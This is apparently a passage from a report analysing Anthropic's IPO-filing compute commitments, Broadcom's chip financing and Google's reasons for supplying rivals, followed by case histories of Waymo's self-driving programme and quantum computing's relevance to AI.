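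News reports and commentators count these obligations differently. Forlini's total of $542 billion to $567 billion combines the later TPU capacity with $417 billion of other commitments. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives up to $750 billion, including chip leases, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) estimates roughly $800 billion. Anthropic's first filing left the total blank, but the amended one lists about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Sean notes that Anthropic's table of obligations does not include the later TPU capacity. If the $895.4 billion also excludes it, the total exceeds $1 trillion.

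These totals mix payments that Anthropic must make with payments it may never make. Kahn writes that Anthropic has pledged at least $389.9 billion to Amazon, Alphabet, SpaceX and Microsoft. That figure adds SpaceX's maximum to the other three companies' minimums, so "at least" is wrong. Those three minimums total $269.4 billion in the first filing and $276.2 billion in the amended filing. The amended figure is about 31 percent of Anthropic's own total.

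### How Broadcom finances Google's chips

Under the $125.2 billion lease, Anthropic will use TPUs without going through Google's cloud. The lease is part of the Anthropic Direct programme, which Forlini describes as setting up Anthropic's own data centres. Anthropic will own very little of them. Partners will find the land and power and manage the buildings, and Anthropic will rent the chips. Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*).

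Somebody else therefore has to buy the chips. Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley (2026) announced a $63 billion deal on the day of Anthropic's filing, for chips that Broadcom will start delivering in 2027. The deal works in three steps:

1. Lenders put money into a new company whose only business is to own the chips.
2. The new company buys accelerators and networking equipment from Broadcom and leases them to Anthropic.
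3. Broadcom supports the chips' residual value, which is what they will still be worth later, up to the amount of the loans that must be repaid first.

The third step makes the loans safer because Broadcom bears much of the loss if old accelerators turn out to be nearly worthless. An earlier deal, in which investors lent roughly $35 billion for Anthropic's TPUs, also relied on Broadcom's support.

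Broadcom has also agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes, which are promises to pay later, instead of cash for Anthropic's quarterly fees on the lease. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found the terms in the contracts attached to the filing. The notes normally carry 9 percent interest a year, or 13 percent if Anthropic issues them while it is in breach of the agreement. Broadcom adds the interest to the debt every quarter. After four years, $1 billion of notes would grow to about $1.43 billion at the lower rate and $1.67 billion at the higher one.

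The notes could cover about a third of the lease, and some may become Anthropic shares. KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters report, cites a warning in the filing that a large part of the rent could fall due immediately if Anthropic missed certain payments. Anthropic might then be unable to use the notes to pay it, just when it most needed the credit.

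Anthropic blacked out the chip prices in the published contracts, so outsiders can't check whether it gets the 30 percent saving that SemiAnalysis thought possible for a large customer. They therefore can't tell from the contracts how much Anthropic, a rival of Google, benefits from Google's chip programme.

### Shareholders, lenders and landlords

Google and Amazon both supply Anthropic and own part of it. Under agreements from March and April 2026, Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's preferred shares and Amazon bought about $5 billion. Google will provide up to $20 billion more on request until December 2030 if Anthropic meets revenue targets and some conditions in its compute contracts. Amazon will provide up to $15 billion more, in $5 billion steps, as Anthropic reaches the compute capacity milestones in their agreements. Anthropic can therefore raise money by expanding its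 use of Amazon's data centres, which gives it a reason to prefer them even if another supplier charges a little less.

Neither Google nor Amazon can outvote Anthropic's managers. The new preferred shares that Google bought carry no votes, and a company owned by Anthropic's founders controls 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. The agreements limit Google to 14.99 percent of Anthropic and Amazon to 12 percent, although each can waive its own limit. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google's $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026) reports that Google also had an option to buy up to $10 billion of non-voting stock at the IPO price. Using the option would reduce the money available under the $20 billion facility.

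SpaceX, which owns xAI, rents computing capacity to Anthropic at both of its Memphis data centres, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. The chips there are Nvidia GPUs, so Anthropic's supplier is a competitor that bought its chips instead of spending ten years designing them. Google has owned a stake in SpaceX since 2015 and now rents GPUs from it too. Google is therefore a part-owner of two companies that compete with its own models, SpaceX and Anthropic.

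The SpaceX contracts are very large but easy to end. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, in December 2026. The periods in which neither side can cancel end in January and March 2027. If Anthropic gave 90 days' notice at the first opportunity, it would pay at most about $22 billion from December onwards, less than a fifth of the $120.5 billion maximum.

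Outsiders can see only some of these deals. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with documents that its suppliers, investors and hosts filed in 2026, and found 18 relationships, only four of which both sides had named. Even when both sides report the same item, their figures can differ. Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same notes were $15.7 billion apart. Calculations that depend on the value of these holdings are therefore rough.

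### Why Google supplies its competitors

Selling more chips lowers the design cost per chip. Suppose a new TPU and its software cost Google $5 billion to develop. The development cost would be $5,000 per chip if Google made one million and $2,500 if it made two million. That $2,500 saving is modest next to the cost of running an Ironwood chip for four years, which is roughly $36,000 based on SemiAnalysis's estimates. Bigger orders may also help Google obtain scarce manufacturing capacity and memory, which could be worth more than the saving on design.

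Google can also profit from AI without having the best model. Google Cloud's revenue doubled to $31 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 24 percent of Alphabet's total. Sean spreads Anthropic's minimum payment evenly over the contract and gets $16.5 billion a year. That is about $4.1 billion a quarter, which would be 13 percent of Google Cloud's third-quarter revenue. Anthropic has to pay the minimum even if its Claude models take customers from Google's Gemini.

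Shares in a rival work as a hedge because they gain value if the rival wins. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, cites one quarter in which Amazon reported a gain of $12.3 billion, mainly from its Anthropic stock. Google's protection is limited, because a 14.99 percent stake would gain only about $15 billion if customers leaving Google raised Anthropic's value by $100 billion. The hedge works better when both companies are growing, but Google needs it least then.

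Supplying outside customers as well as its own businesses is expensive for Alphabet. Its $51.4 billion of capital expenditure in the third quarter far exceeded Google Cloud's revenue and pushed its free cash flow below zero, and its shares fell after it reported the results. Google had already announced plans to raise $80 billion for AI infrastructure, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). The same data centres also serve Google's advertising business and DeepMind, but contracts like Anthropic's help to justify the spending.

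Google would be in trouble if customers such as Anthropic could not pay. Anthropic's customers can mostly reduce their use of Claude, or stop, at short notice. Kahn reports that at the end of June they had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of future work, a small fraction of Anthropic's minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. The danger is not immediate, because Anthropic owed $69.8 billion over the 12 months from the end of September and had about $146.7 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit before it raised any money in the IPO.

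The greater risk for Google may be that Anthropic succeeds. DeepMind can't use the TPUs that Anthropic is using, and Anthropic's best model outscored Google's in autumn 2026. Google could have kept more chips for DeepMind, but Anthropic might then have bought more from Nvidia, Amazon or SpaceX. Google would have lost the revenue and perhaps slowed its rival only a little. Selling is therefore the better choice as long as other suppliers have chips to offer, but the decision is harder in a severe shortage.

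### Who depends on whom

These sales have given some developers more ways to obtain compute. Anthropic runs its models on TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026) reports that the company agreed to that purchase in July 2026. Forlini writes that the software Anthropic built to assign each job to a suitable chip took "years of significant investment". A developer that can move its work between chips has some bargaining power with every supplier.

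Few companies can do the same. The smallest of the three minimum cloud commitments is $44.9 billion, and Broadcom will not lend a start-up $42 billion towards its rent. By November 2026, customers had reserved all of Google's TPUs. TPU sales have so far helped Anthropic compete with Google, and may soon help OpenAI and Meta do so. They have done much less for companies that were not already among the leaders. Oracle's offer may help smaller customers, if Oracle has chips left for them.

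In the filing, Anthropic tells investors that it depends on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and that they could "prioritize their own compute needs" over Anthropic's. It warns that they could also use what they learn about its business and compute needs to compete with it, a concern competition authorities have also raised. Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning isn't evidence that any supplier has done this. No public record shows Google or Amazon holding back chips it had promised Anthropic.

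The contracts nevertheless protect Anthropic's money better than its supply. If Microsoft fails to deliver some capacity, Anthropic can cancel that part and keep the money, but it still has to find other chips, which is hard in a shortage. According to Sean, Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from others was arriving late.

Anthropic's third-quarter results give an idea of what such a gap costs. The company bought $5.0 billion of compute at short notice, about half of its $9.9 billion bill for compute and infrastructure. It said this compute "costs significantly more" than similar compute under its long contracts. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third, mainly because of the short-term compute and a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations, according to Rijo's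 account of the filing. Any late buyer in a tight market would have paid more, so the high price does not prove that suppliers were exploiting a rival.

Suppliers have more influence when a developer is struggling. Anthropic's access to the 3.5 gigawatts of TPUs depends on its continued commercial success, Tom's Hardware reports, and Google can defer some of its funding if Anthropic misses its revenue targets. Any careful lender would ask for similar terms, but Google, unlike a bank, also sells a chatbot that competes with Anthropic's.

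Suppliers also depend on Anthropic. Its minimum payments make up about 19 percent of the $578 billion of future business that Amazon's cloud had under contract at the end of September, and it is likely to be Broadcom's largest compute customer in 2027. If Google or Amazon withheld computing capacity from Anthropic, the company would damage its own revenue, the value of its Anthropic shares and its reputation with other buyers. Both therefore have strong reasons to deliver, at least while they think that Anthropic's payments are worth more to them than weakening a competitor.

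SpaceX's flexible terms limit Anthropic's bill, but they also make SpaceX its least secure supplier, because SpaceX will soon be able to take back all of its capacity on 90 days' notice. At $3.1 billion a month, that capacity would cost Anthropic about $37 billion a year, compared with a yearly average of about $34 billion for the Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimums combined. If xAI needed more chips to train a promising model, it could get them by cutting off a competitor. SpaceX would then lose a very large rent, so this is unlikely but possible.

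Long contracts also put pressure on Anthropic to race. The company tells investors that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments, and some of Google's money also depends on Anthropic's revenue. Delaying a new model for several months of extra testing would reduce sales while Anthropic's bills stayed the same. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does. Anthropic's cash would cover a delay of a few months, so the contracts don't force it to release an unsafe model. But they make delays more expensive, and increasingly so as more of the capacity arrives.

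## Case history: self-driving cars

Google has funded self-driving cars since 2009. The programme grew into Waymo, a taxi company that now operates in 15 American cities and still appears to lose a lot of money. Its history helps test whether long-term spending in one field helps a company build advanced AI in another. Waymo's parent, Alphabet, also owns Google DeepMind, so people, chips and data could easily have moved from the car project to work on language models.

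### From a research project to half a million rides a week

The project was first led by Sebastian Thrun, a Stanford computer scientist whose team had won the US Defense Department's 2005 desert race for driverless vehicles. In its annual report for 2016, Alphabet announced that the project had become a separate company, Waymo, under John Krafcik, an experienced car executive. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix, Arizona, in October 2020, 11 years after the project began.

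Growth since then has been much faster:

| Date | Driverless miles so far | Rides per week |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | 1 million | 10,000 |
| Second half of 2024 | 25 million | 100,000 |
| February 2026 | Nearly 200 million | 400,000 |
| Latest figures for 2026 | 271 million (June) | More than 500,000 (November) |

Waymo took about 14 years to drive its first million miles, a total it reported in February 2023 (Waymo, 2023). The next 270 million took less than three and a half years. Weekly rides rose 25-fold in two years (early counts are from eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* and Fortune, 2024). eWeek then wrote that Waymo could reach a million rides a week by early 2026, but growth slowed and it had reached only 400,000 by then.

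Waymo served six metropolitan areas in February 2026. By September it had opened in 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). Most of its business is still in California, where it gave about 357,000 rides a week in September. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that 47.9 percent of Waymo's California miles between July and September carried no passenger, up from 41.1 percent in the previous quarter. Remote staff had to help a car about four times for every 100 rides.

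Waymo has had particular trouble on freeways. It opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, stopped them in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones, and resumed them in late July. On 5 November, three cars drove into another construction zone. Popa (2026), in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*, reports that California banned Waymo from its freeways six days later and that the company paused freeway rides everywhere. Waymo calculates that its cars have had 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The human figures cover only ordinary streets, so the comparison provides little evidence about safety on freeways.

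### What the cars have cost

In February 2026 Waymo raised $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion, according to its announcement, *Accelerating our global growth* (2026). Most of the money seems to have come from its owner, Alphabet, which contributed $13 billion according to Bloomberg's *Waymo Raises $16 Billion From Alphabet and Others to Expand* (2026). That leaves $3 billion from outside investors, enough for about 2.4 percent of the company, so the valuation depends on what a few outsiders would pay for a small stake.

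Waymo also borrowed $5 billion in October, its first loan. It had sought $2 billion to $3 billion, and a source told Octus, a credit news service, that even a loan that size would be among the largest ever to a company with negative operating earnings. Reuters reported that the interest rate could be more than five percentage points above the benchmark. On $5 billion, that margin alone would cost at least $250 million a year.

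Alphabet doesn't publish Waymo's profits or losses. It reports them as part of Other Bets, a division that combines several businesses and lost about $50 billion from 2015 to 2025. That total includes $41.0 billion for nine of the years, with the 2015 to 2017 losses taken from Alphabet's annual report for 2017, the 2019 to 2021 losses from Alphabet (2022), and the 2023 to 2025 losses from Alphabet's *Information about Segments and Geographic Areas*. It also includes the losses Alphabet originally reported for the other two years, about $3.4 billion for 2018 and $6.1 billion for 2022.

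| Years | Operating loss in each year ($ billion) | Total ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–2017 | 3.5, 3.6, 3.4 | 10.4 |
| 2018 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 2019–2021 | 4.8, 4.5, 5.3 | 14.6 |
| 2022 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| 2023–2025 | 4.1, 4.4, 7.5 | 16.1 |
| All 11 years | | About 50 |

Other Bets, the Alphabet division that houses Waymo, lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.43 billion a year earlier, according to *The Alphabet division that houses Waymo brought in $372 million last quarter* (Hong, 2026). It lost more in the last three months of 2025, $3.6 billion, when Alphabet recorded a $2.1 billion charge for paying Waymo's employees, according to figures reproduced by the stockbroker James Sharp.

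Waymo's losses since 2015 are probably well below $50 billion, because Alphabet's Other Bets division has also paid for many other projects. In 2017 it included the health company Verily, an internet service, the ageing-research company Calico and the X laboratory. It also included Nest, which makes smart thermostats and cameras, until Alphabet moved Nest into Google in 2018 and restated the 2017 results, as Quartz (2018) reported. DeepMind was in Other Bets until the start of 2023, so part of the $50 billion went to a frontier AI laboratory.

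The sum also leaves out some of Waymo's costs. It doesn't cover the project's first six years. Alphabet now records the cost of developing its general AI models outside Other Bets, so if Waymo uses one of those models, its accounts may not include that cost.

### Programmes that stopped and programmes that continued

Several other large companies tried to build self-driving cars, and about half of them gave up.

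| Owner | Programme | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| General Motors | Cruise, bought in 2016 | Stopped funding robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion |
| Ford and Volkswagen | Argo AI, from 2017 | Closed it in October 2022; Ford wrote off $2.7 billion |
| Uber | In-house, from 2015 | Transferred it to the start-up Aurora in a deal announced in December 2020, and invested $400 million in Aurora |
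| Apple | In-house, from 2014 | Cancelled it in February 2024, after reportedly spending more than $10 billion |
| Tesla | In-house, from about 2014 | Opened a small robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 |
| Baidu | In-house, from 2013 | Passed 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025 |
| Amazon | Zoox, bought in 2020 | Opened to the public in Las Vegas in September 2025 |

Accidents contributed to two of the failures. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. In 2023, a Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, and California withdrew the company's permit. Ford closed Argo because it thought profitable driverless cars were still a long way off. None of these owners was short of money at the start, and Apple was one of the world's richest companies when it ended its car project.

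Baidu is the closest parallel to Google. It runs a search engine, designs AI chips, builds language models called Ernie and has a robotaxi business similar in size to Waymo's. Yet it isn't well ahead of other Chinese developers, as it ought to be if self-driving cars gave a company a large advantage in general AI. DeepSeek and Z.ai, which have no self-driving cars, built some of China's strongest models. OpenAI and Anthropic have none either, so a driving programme isn't necessary for building frontier models, though it could still help.

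### People who moved to AI laboratories

Andrej Karpathy is the best-known researcher to have moved between AI labs and self-driving cars. He was a founding member of OpenAI, left in 2017 to lead the vision team for Tesla's driver-assistance system, and returned to OpenAI in 2023. Elon Musk, who runs both Tesla and xAI, said in 2024 that the Tesla engineer Ethan Knight had joined xAI because he would otherwise have gone to OpenAI. David Lau, a Tesla vice-president of software, joined OpenAI in 2025. When Apple cancelled its car, it moved many of the project's staff to generative AI.

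These examples show that AI laboratories wanted people who had worked on self-driving software. It's unclear from them how much the laboratories gained, since Karpathy was already a leading researcher before he joined Tesla. Nobody seems to have counted how many people made such moves.

Most of the leaders who left Google's car project kept working on self-driving vehicles. Chris Urmson, who ran the project after Thrun, co-founded Aurora. Bryan Salesky co-founded Argo, and Anthony Levandowski started a self-driving truck company that Uber bought. They took their knowledge to Google's rivals in self-driving, where it was most useful.

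Researchers have also moved from AI laboratories to work on self-driving cars. Vincent Vanhoucke led robotics research at Google before he joined Waymo, and Mingxing Tan designed widely used image-recognition networks at Google Brain. Both appear in the acknowledgements of a Waymo article about simulation. Alphabet told investors on its results call for the last quarter of 2022 that DeepMind was increasingly working with groups across Google and Other Bets.

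### Dojo and Tesla's ties to xAI

Tesla went further than any other carmaker in building computers to train its driving software. In 2021 it presented Dojo, a supercomputer that would train the software on video recorded by customers' cars. Each of Dojo's D1 chips had a peak speed of 362 trillion 16-bit operations a second, compared with 275 trillion for Google's TPU v4.

Tesla also kept buying Nvidia's chips, and in August 2025 it disbanded the Dojo team. Musk said the chips Tesla was designing for its cars and robots could also do the training, so a second design was a waste of effort. About 20 of Dojo's engineers had already left for DensityAI, a data-centre hardware start-up. In January 2026 Musk said Tesla would start work on a third version of Dojo. There is no sign that Dojo ever trained a leading language model.

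Tesla has helped xAI in other ways. In late 2023 Musk had Nvidia send 12,000 H100 chips meant for Tesla to X, his social network, which worked closely with xAI. He later said that Tesla had nowhere to install them. Even if xAI had received all of them, they would have made up only about 2 percent of its computing power at the end of 2025. In January 2026 Tesla agreed to invest $2 billion in xAI, and it has also sold xAI large batteries for its data centres.

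None of this help depended on self-driving research. Any company Musk controlled could have provided money or given up its place in Nvidia's queue. Tesla's self-driving programme did give it a reason to order so many chips, but this made Tesla a competitor for scarce chips as well as a source of them.

Google's self-driving project was an early user of TPUs, which the company had designed for other services. The project may have given the chip designers some useful feedback, but it accounted for only a small part of the demand for TPUs.

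### How Waymo uses Genie and Gemini

Simulation is the clearest technical link between Waymo and DeepMind. A fleet of cars rarely sees a tornado, a flooded street or a vehicle coming the wrong way down a road, so its recordings contain few examples from which driving software could learn. Waymo (2026) describes a system called the Waymo World Model, which generates such scenes. A world model is an AI model that predicts how a scene will change, including in response to somebody's actions. Waymo's works like this:

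1. DeepMind trains Genie 3, a general world model, on a very large and varied collection of videos. Genie 3 learns what many kinds of objects and weather look like.
2. Waymo trains it further to generate lidar data along with the camera images. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses, and ordinary videos don't contain it.
3. An engineer describes a scene in words, or sets out the roads, traffic lights and other vehicles. The engineer can also start from a real drive or a dashcam video.
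4. The model generates what the car's cameras and lidar would detect.
5. The driving software chooses an action, such as braking, and the model generates the next moment to match.

The fifth step lets engineers test what would have happened if the car had acted differently. For example, if the car gave way in a recording, they can test whether it could safely have gone first. Many older simulators rebuild a street from recordings, and their images break down when the simulated car strays too far from the original route, because no camera filmed the missing views. Genie 3 generates plausible versions of those views. It also retains details that are out of sight, which earlier world models lost almost immediately, according to *Waymo leverages Genie 3 to create a world model for self-driving cars*.

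A plausible simulated scene can still be inaccurate, and Waymo hasn't published how much the system improves its driving. Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) reports that the company expects the system to help it expand to more cities. Waymo announced the system in February, but its cars still drove into construction zones in May and November. Construction zones are far more common than tornadoes, so the cars need more than training on unusual scenes.

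Waymo uses Google's Gemini models in a similar way. In 2024 its researchers presented EMMA, an experimental driving system built on Gemini. EMMA takes in camera images and directions and writes the car's future positions as text. Because Gemini was trained on a wide range of text and images, EMMA can draw on general knowledge that would be hard to collect on the road. It was too slow and expensive for everyday use, could consider only a few images at a time and didn't use lidar. Waymo has since used Gemini to train the part of its driving software that interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle in the road.

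With both Genie and Gemini, general AI helps the cars rather than the reverse. Waymo attributes Genie 3's broad knowledge to its varied training videos, and contrasts it with the limited experience that a fleet can collect. Waymo thanks DeepMind researchers for their advice but doesn't mention DeepMind using any Waymo recordings or methods to build Genie. This doesn't prove that there was no such help, since Google could be keeping it secret.

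The best evidence that self-driving research helped other AI research comes from outside Google. In 2023 Wayve, a British self-driving start-up, published GAIA-1, a world model that generates driving videos from text, earlier video and a car's actions. It appeared several months before DeepMind presented the first Genie. Driving companies had an early practical need for world models, and their published work may have encouraged other researchers. But DeepMind and others were already studying world models for games and robots, so they would probably have reached the same point without self-driving research.

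### The value of driving data

Waymo's 271 million driverless miles are very valuable for teaching a car to drive, but less useful for training a language model, which learns mostly from text, or a general video model, which needs variety. If the cars averaged 15 miles an hour, which is a guess, those miles would come to about 18 million hours of driving. YouTube's users upload around 500 hours of video a minute, or 260 million hours a year, so they would match Waymo's total in less than a month, and their videos show far more than streets. Each Waymo car has many cameras, but these mostly film the same street from different angles.

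Unlike most online videos, recordings from cars include exact distances and the car's own actions, so a model can learn from them what happens after a vehicle brakes or turns. This could be useful for robots, and Tesla has reused some of its driving technology in Optimus, its humanoid robot. The strongest general models have not needed driving data so far, but it could become much more important if advanced AI turns out to need a lot of experience of acting in the physical world.

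### Money and engineers kept away from language models

A company that spends money and talent on cars has less of both for everything else. The money was probably not a serious loss for Google. Other Bets' losses over 11 years total about $50 billion, slightly less than Alphabet's capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026. Alphabet's reported $13 billion contribution to Waymo in February would have covered about 23 days of spending at that rate.

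The division took a much larger share of Alphabet's resources in earlier years. In 2016 it lost $3.6 billion, while the whole company's capital expenditure was $10.2 billion. But language models were cheap to develop then, so more money would hardly have helped. Even the largest Transformer in Google's 2017 paper needed only eight Nvidia chips. By the time training became very expensive, Alphabet's spending on AI far exceeded what it had ever spent on cars.

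Engineers are harder to replace than money, because a laboratory can't easily hire someone else with the same experience. Vanhoucke and Tan could have worked on Gemini instead of cars. But many of Waymo's staff work on sensors, vehicles and city operations, and wouldn't otherwise have built language models. Some of the others might have left Google for another self-driving company if Waymo hadn't existed.

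Apple's car project may have set the company back more. About 2,000 people were working on it when Apple cancelled it, more than a year after the release of ChatGPT. In January 2026 Apple agreed to use Google's Gemini models for a new version of its Siri assistant. If the car project delayed Apple's work on language models, it slowed AI progress slightly and left the field with one fewer strong competitor. However, Apple had also invested much less than its rivals in data centres and was more cautious about using customers' data, so the car project doesn't fully explain why it fell behind.

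In 2026, spending on AI seems more likely to limit spending on self-driving cars than the reverse. Alphabet lost $482 billion of market value the day after it published its third-quarter results. Analysts blamed the search business, but Hong notes that Waymo now has to expand while Alphabet's shareholders are worried about the company's spending, and that Waymo increasingly relies on outside investors and lenders. If Alphabet had to choose, it would probably cut spending on cars before spending on AI.

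### Evidence about patience

Google's experience shows that ten years without a commercial product need not mean failure. Investors who wanted their money back within ten years would have stopped the project in 2019, a year before Waymo opened its driverless service to the public. The long wait has paid off on paper, since the February valuation, excluding the $16 billion of new money, is $110 billion, more than twice the division's total losses. But that value depends on profits Waymo has yet to earn, and a long freeway ban would make them harder to achieve.

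One success can't show how often patience works. Apple also waited ten years and ended up with no product. Alphabet's patience may have been partly a result of Waymo's progress, because owners are more willing to keep funding a project that is going well. General Motors might have continued if Cruise had avoided its accident, and a similar accident at Waymo might have led Alphabet to stop.

Aurora is a useful comparison because it took over Uber's programme without a rich parent company. It raised money from investors and the stock market, and in 2025 it began carrying freight in driverless trucks between Dallas and Houston. Its business is much smaller than Waymo's, and both companies still lose money. Even so, Aurora kept the programme going for years after Uber, a far larger company, stopped funding it.

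## Case history: quantum computing

Large companies have been at least as patient with quantum computing as Google has been with self-driving cars, but quantum computers are still mainly research instruments. They could affect the AI race if they helped train or run AI models, or if they gave their owners some other advantage over rival developers.

### Qubits, errors and error correction

A bit in an ordinary computer is either 0 or 1. A qubit can be in a combination of both, which physicists describe with two numbers whose squares give the chances of reading a 0 or a 1. Describing 300 qubits together can take 2³⁰⁰ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. But reading the 300 qubits gives only 300 ordinary bits. A quantum algorithm therefore has to make the wrong answers cancel out and the right ones reinforce each other, and researchers know how to do this for only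 some problems.

On the best large machines in 2024, about 1 in 1,000 two-qubit operations went wrong, while many useful programs need an error rate below 1 in 10 billion. Error correction spreads one reliable "logical" qubit over many physical ones and repeatedly checks small groups of them for errors. *Surface code quantum error correction incorporating accurate error propagation* (2010) dates its invention to 1995. A year later, theorists proved that it can keep a computation of any length reliable if every component's error rate is below a certain threshold. Above the threshold, adding qubits makes the computation less reliable, because they introduce more errors than the checks remove.

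### Google's results from Sycamore to Willow

In 2019 Google's 53-qubit Sycamore chip took 200 seconds to sample the outputs of a random program, a task with no practical use. Google estimated that a supercomputer would need 10,000 years, but IBM replied that two and a half days would be enough. In 2024 a team in China did the task about seven times faster than Sycamore had, using 1,432 Nvidia GPUs, the kind of chip that AI companies buy.

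Google's next important chip, the 105-qubit Willow of 2024, was the first to show clearly that errors fall as an error-correcting code grows. Google Quantum AI and collaborators (2024), in *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold*, used a code laid out on a square grid. Its error rate roughly follows this rule:

ε ∝ (p / p_thr)^((d + 1)/2)

Here ε is the logical qubit's error rate, p is the error rate of the physical qubits and p_thr is the threshold. The distance d is the width of the grid, and a code of distance d uses 2d² − 1 physical qubits. Each time d increases by two, the logical error rate is multiplied by p / p_thr. On Willow, the logical error rate fell by a factor of 2.14 at each step, so the physical error rate was a little under half the threshold.

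| Distance | Physical qubits | Logical error rate per cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17 | About 0.65%, implied by the factor of 2.14 |
| 5 | 49 | About 0.31%, implied by the factor of 2.14 |
| 7 | 97 | 0.143%, measured |
| 27 | 1,457 | About 0.0001%, projected |

The largest code kept its information 2.4 times as long as the best single qubit on the chip. Halving the error rate of the physical qubits would cut the errors of a distance-27 code about 16,000-fold. But Willow only stored information in its logical qubit and didn't calculate with it. In a related test on a 72-qubit chip, bursts of errors occurred about once an hour, for reasons the researchers did not understand.

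In October 2025 Google announced Quantum Echoes, a program that runs a series of operations, disturbs one qubit and then runs the operations backwards to see how far the disturbance spread. Google estimated that Willow did this 13,000 times faster than a leading supercomputer could. Another quantum computer can check the result, which was not practical for Sycamore's random samples. Google also used the method to study two small molecules, but ordinary computers could still do those calculations.

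The main result of 2026 was a 40-fold reduction in errors in "magic states", which are specially prepared for use in calculation. Error-correcting codes make some operations easy, but an ordinary computer can efficiently imitate any program that uses only those. The other operations consume magic states. Rosenfeld, Gidney and colleagues (2025), in *Magic state cultivation on a superconducting quantum processor*, prepared these states on Willow, checked them and discarded any that looked faulty. This reduced errors to about 1 in 10,000, although only 8 percent of attempts survived. *Science* published the work in October 2026. The experiment used 54 of Willow's qubits, according to *Google cuts quantum error rate 40-fold with magic state technique* (Rojas, 2026). A program that needed a billion magic states would still have around 100,000 errors, so Google needs to reduce the error rate much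 further.

### IBM, Microsoft, Amazon and two companies that stopped

IBM has published the most detailed timetable. It plans a machine called Starling for 2029, with 200 logical qubits that can carry out 100 million operations, and a successor for 2033, with 2,000 logical qubits and a billion operations. *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) estimates that some early practical uses, such as certified random numbers, will need between a million and a billion operations, while chemistry, materials, codebreaking and optimisation will need between a billion and a trillion. If IBM keeps to its schedule, it will reach the bottom of the second, more valuable range in 2033.

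Microsoft chose a harder route, topological qubits, which would store information jointly across the two ends of a tiny wire so that a disturbance at one end couldn't easily corrupt it. This depends on unusual quantum states called Majorana zero modes, and physicists dispute whether Microsoft has made them. In 2018 a Microsoft-funded group in Delft reported strong evidence for them in *Nature*, but retracted the paper in 2021 after outside physicists found problems with its data. In February 2025 Microsoft presented Majorana 1, a chip that it said contained eight topological qubits. *Nature*'s editors noted that the accompanying paper was not evidence of Majorana modes. Microsoft replied that it had since made further measurements, but many physicists remained unconvinced when it presented them, and after twenty years of funding the company still had no qubit that the field accepted.

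Amazon rents out other companies' quantum computers through its cloud and also designs its own. Its Ocelot chip, announced in February 2025, uses qubits that rarely suffer one of the two main kinds of error, so most of the error correction can target the other. Amazon says this could reduce the cost of error correction by up to 90 percent, but Ocelot is a small prototype.

Alibaba closed its quantum laboratory in November 2023 and gave the equipment to Zhejiang University. Baidu gave its laboratory to a research institute in Beijing a few weeks later. Alibaba went on to develop some of the world's most widely used open models, including Qwen3.5, which SemiAnalysis used to compare chips. Closing Alibaba's laboratory may have helped a little by freeing money, although it reportedly employed only about 30 people.

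### Why training data is a poor fit

Quantum computers are badly suited to training language models because training takes an enormous amount of text and quantum computers load ordinary data slowly. A future machine with 10,000 logical qubits that could load one bit into each of them every 10 microseconds, which is optimistic, would take in a billion bits a second. An Nvidia H100 reads its own memory about 27,000 times faster. Reading a quantum computer's answer also destroys the state that produced it, so the machine usually has to load the data again for every run.

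Slow data loading can cancel even an exponential speed-up. An algorithm that needs only 30 steps to process a billion numbers is not much use if loading them takes a billion steps. Some researchers have proposed a quantum memory that could look up many entries at once, but nobody has built a large one, and it would need at least as many components as entries.

Hoefler, Häner and Troyer (2023) argue in *Disentangling Hype from Practicality* that a quantum speed-up is practical only if it appears on problems of a reasonable size and within a reasonable time. All three worked for Microsoft, which had no obvious reason to play down quantum computing.

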